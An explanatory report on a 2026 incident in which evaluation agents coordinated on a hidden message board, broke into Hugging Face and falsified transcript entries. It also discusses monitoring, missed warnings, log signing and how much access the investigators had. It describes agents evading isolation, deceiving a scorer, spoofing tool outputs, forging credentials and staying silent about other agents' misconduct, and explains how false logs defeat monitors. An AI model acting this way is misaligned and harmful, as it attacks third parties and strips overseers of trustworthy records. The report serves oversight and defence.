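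Using several monitors helps most when each catches sessions the others miss. An older model is less likely to share a new model's faults, but it may also be less able to interpret what a new agent is doing. A smaller, cheaper version of the current model is a weaker safeguard. As one reader pointed out, it learned from the larger model and may have picked up its faults.

### The attack on Hugging Face

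In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task identifies a flaw in a program, and the agent must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work in isolation, without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had set up in an internal service for software packages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face,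 a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

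Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut to the correct flag for any task. But the published description of ExploitGym led them to expect a scorer that would act as a detector, reading their transcripts and rejecting any flag obtained in an unintended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they looked for ways to falsify their transcripts so that the shortcut would look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test never made this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

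### When monitoring noticed

The chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. The coverage of 99.9% applied to employees' coding agents, and the most dangerous agents were elsewhere. OpenAI did receive several other warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet | Leaders of the July response did not grasp its significance |
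| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations |

The agents set up their new board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The June case was mainly a failure to act, because the tool issued an alert and staff correctly identified the evaluation and the message board behind it.

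OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents were very open in their reasoning. One that found the board wrote, "We've found other agents!" But OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring techniques with the incident in mind, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch something unfamiliar.

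OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June alert might have stopped the evaluation. In a discussion of METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader feared that similar incidents could still go unnoticed if agents became more discreet and staff had to handle many more false alarms. Another replied that a monitor told to look for extreme misconduct should easily recognise agents that cheat, coordinate in secret and attack another company.

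### How many transcripts were false

METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96, or about 7%. In these calls, the command or output in the transcript differed from what had really happened. METR counted any transcript with at least one false entry, and most of the other entries in those transcripts may be accurate. OpenAI had selected only transcripts from agents that used the message board or took part in the intrusion, so the share among all the agents in the evaluation was probably much lower.

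All the false entries that METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output in the transcript was "SPOOFTEST". The agent then celebrated the success in its chain of thought. The investigators could also read the agents' preparations in the transcripts and their discussions of the technique on the message board.

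Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the searching. It checked every transcript for signs of tampering but missed some cases that METR knew of, including one by the agent that had founded the board. METR therefore expects the true number to be somewhat higher than 96. At least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

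METR cannot rule out subtler falsification that left no trace. It argues that agents would probably have gone through stages between crude tests and perfect concealment, and it found no such stages. This argument is reasonable, but the search missed known cases, which weakens it.

In its technical report, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But METR found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied, and thought a scoring model would probably have read transcripts like these. OpenAI may have meant a different set of attempts or a different log. METR's account is more convincing on this point because it describes specific false entries, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and so could not respond to it.

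### Records the agents did not write

The investigators could check the transcripts against a copy of the message board, which OpenAI gave them and which the package service had stored separately. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. Dai and colleagues made the same comparison in their controlled test, using the ledger instead of a message board.

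The actions were missing because some transcripts broke off early and others had lost recent entries when the agent's computing environment restarted. METR concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the share traceable to an exact action could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

The board had limits as a second record. It contained only what agents posted, so it could not show which commands they had run. Agents also tried to edit and delete messages. METR saw no attempt succeed, but agents had administrator access to the computers that ran the board by 19 July, and OpenAI made its copy the next day. METR thinks later changes are unlikely but could not rule them out.

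Another safeguard was that OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately from the log files in the agents' own environment. Many agents edited those log files, but the edits did not change what the investigators read. METR found no case up to 13 July in which an agent changed an earlier entry in its real transcript. The successful falsifications all affected entries as they were being recorded.

Hugging Face's records helped connect the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already revoked them, which led OpenAI to realise that both companies were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation,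 evidence that no change to OpenAI's transcripts could have removed.

### A monitor that reads a false record

If an agent runs a harmful command but the log contains a harmless one, even a perfect behavioural detector will clear the session. Published tests gave detectors accurate records, so the reported error rates do not include this type of failure.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad sessions when the logs are accurate. If agents falsify the incriminating entries in 30% of bad sessions, and the detector misses all of those, it catches only 63%. Its false positive rate stays the same because the logs of honest sessions are still accurate, so a firm that checked only that rate would not notice the drop.

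The chain of thought offered some protection in July. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer that they expected to check their actions, but METR found no evidence that they disguised their reasoning. A monitor that read both the actions and the reasoning could have noticed an agent celebrating a fake output. This protection lasts only while models reason openly, and agents that learn that monitors read their reasoning have a reason to disguise it too.

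### What signing would have changed

Signatures would not have prevented the 96 falsifications, because the recording software would have signed the false entries as it received them.

METR could not determine whether agents altered old transcript entries after 13 July, when they gained much more control over OpenAI's systems. If OpenAI had signed each transcript as it grew and regularly published a hash outside its own network, the investigators could have checked whether entries had changed after each hash was published. Numbering the entries would also have revealed many of the gaps without a search for missing messages.

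The key for signing logs would have needed strong protection. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that the package service used to sign administrators' credentials, and forged valid credentials with it. If a log-signing key had been stored in the same environment, they might have obtained it too and forged logs with it.

To expose the false tool calls, OpenAI would have needed a record of which programs ran, made by a recorder the agents could not reach. Such a record would have shown that the command in the "REAL" example never ran. Some agents had gained full control of the virtual machine around their environment, so the recorder would have had to be outside that machine too. Network traffic records kept on separate equipment could have shown connections that the transcripts omitted. Someone would still have had to compare these records with the transcripts during the evaluation.

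OpenAI's plan includes more sensors on its computers and several independent checks on network traffic. These could provide a second record of what agents do, if the agents can't control them. The plan does not mention signed logs or copies held by an outside party.

The agents themselves began signing messages on 13 July, after one accidentally impersonated another on the board. At least 19 agents published public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed a name, but no certificate authority verified that claim. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so the signature gave it no protection.

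### The investigators' access

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI limited them to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the later compromise of its own systems. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR had said outside investigators need, and METR's report shows how much of it they got:

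| What METR had asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with some gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, as the causes in training were out of scope |

Critics in the LessWrong discussion called the investigation too small and too narrow. One argued that it should not be called independent, since OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite METR again. Another objected that GPT-5.6 Sol had analysed the transcripts even though it had taken part in the attack. The same objection applies to OpenAI's own monitoring, and METR shared the concern. In one case, the model's summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious code change with an innocent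 description. A second analysis by the same kind of model suggested that the first analysis had, if anything, been too harsh.

METR found no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Between three and six of the agents in the incident considered reporting other agents to a human, but none did. Nobody had assigned them to act as monitors, so their silence is only indirect evidence of how a monitor would behave.

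METR answers that it could not have analysed this much material in the time available without AI. It took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR admits that in some judgement calls it took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its findings and praises OpenAI for sharing so much.

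OpenAI gave partly practical reasons for the limits. It said it chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, and that it had blocked access to the main model after the incident, even for its own researchers. When METR asked for a fuller set of transcripts on 3 August, OpenAI said that assembling it would take substantial extra time. It later supplied a broader set and invited the investigators back.

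That extra access changed the findings. The roughly 285 transcripts available on the first two visits covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack, and an early search for deception missed the false tool calls. The investigators found them on the third visit, after OpenAI had provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search that METR could check. If the investigation had ended after the two days first planned, the investigators would have treated every transcript as accurate in their report.
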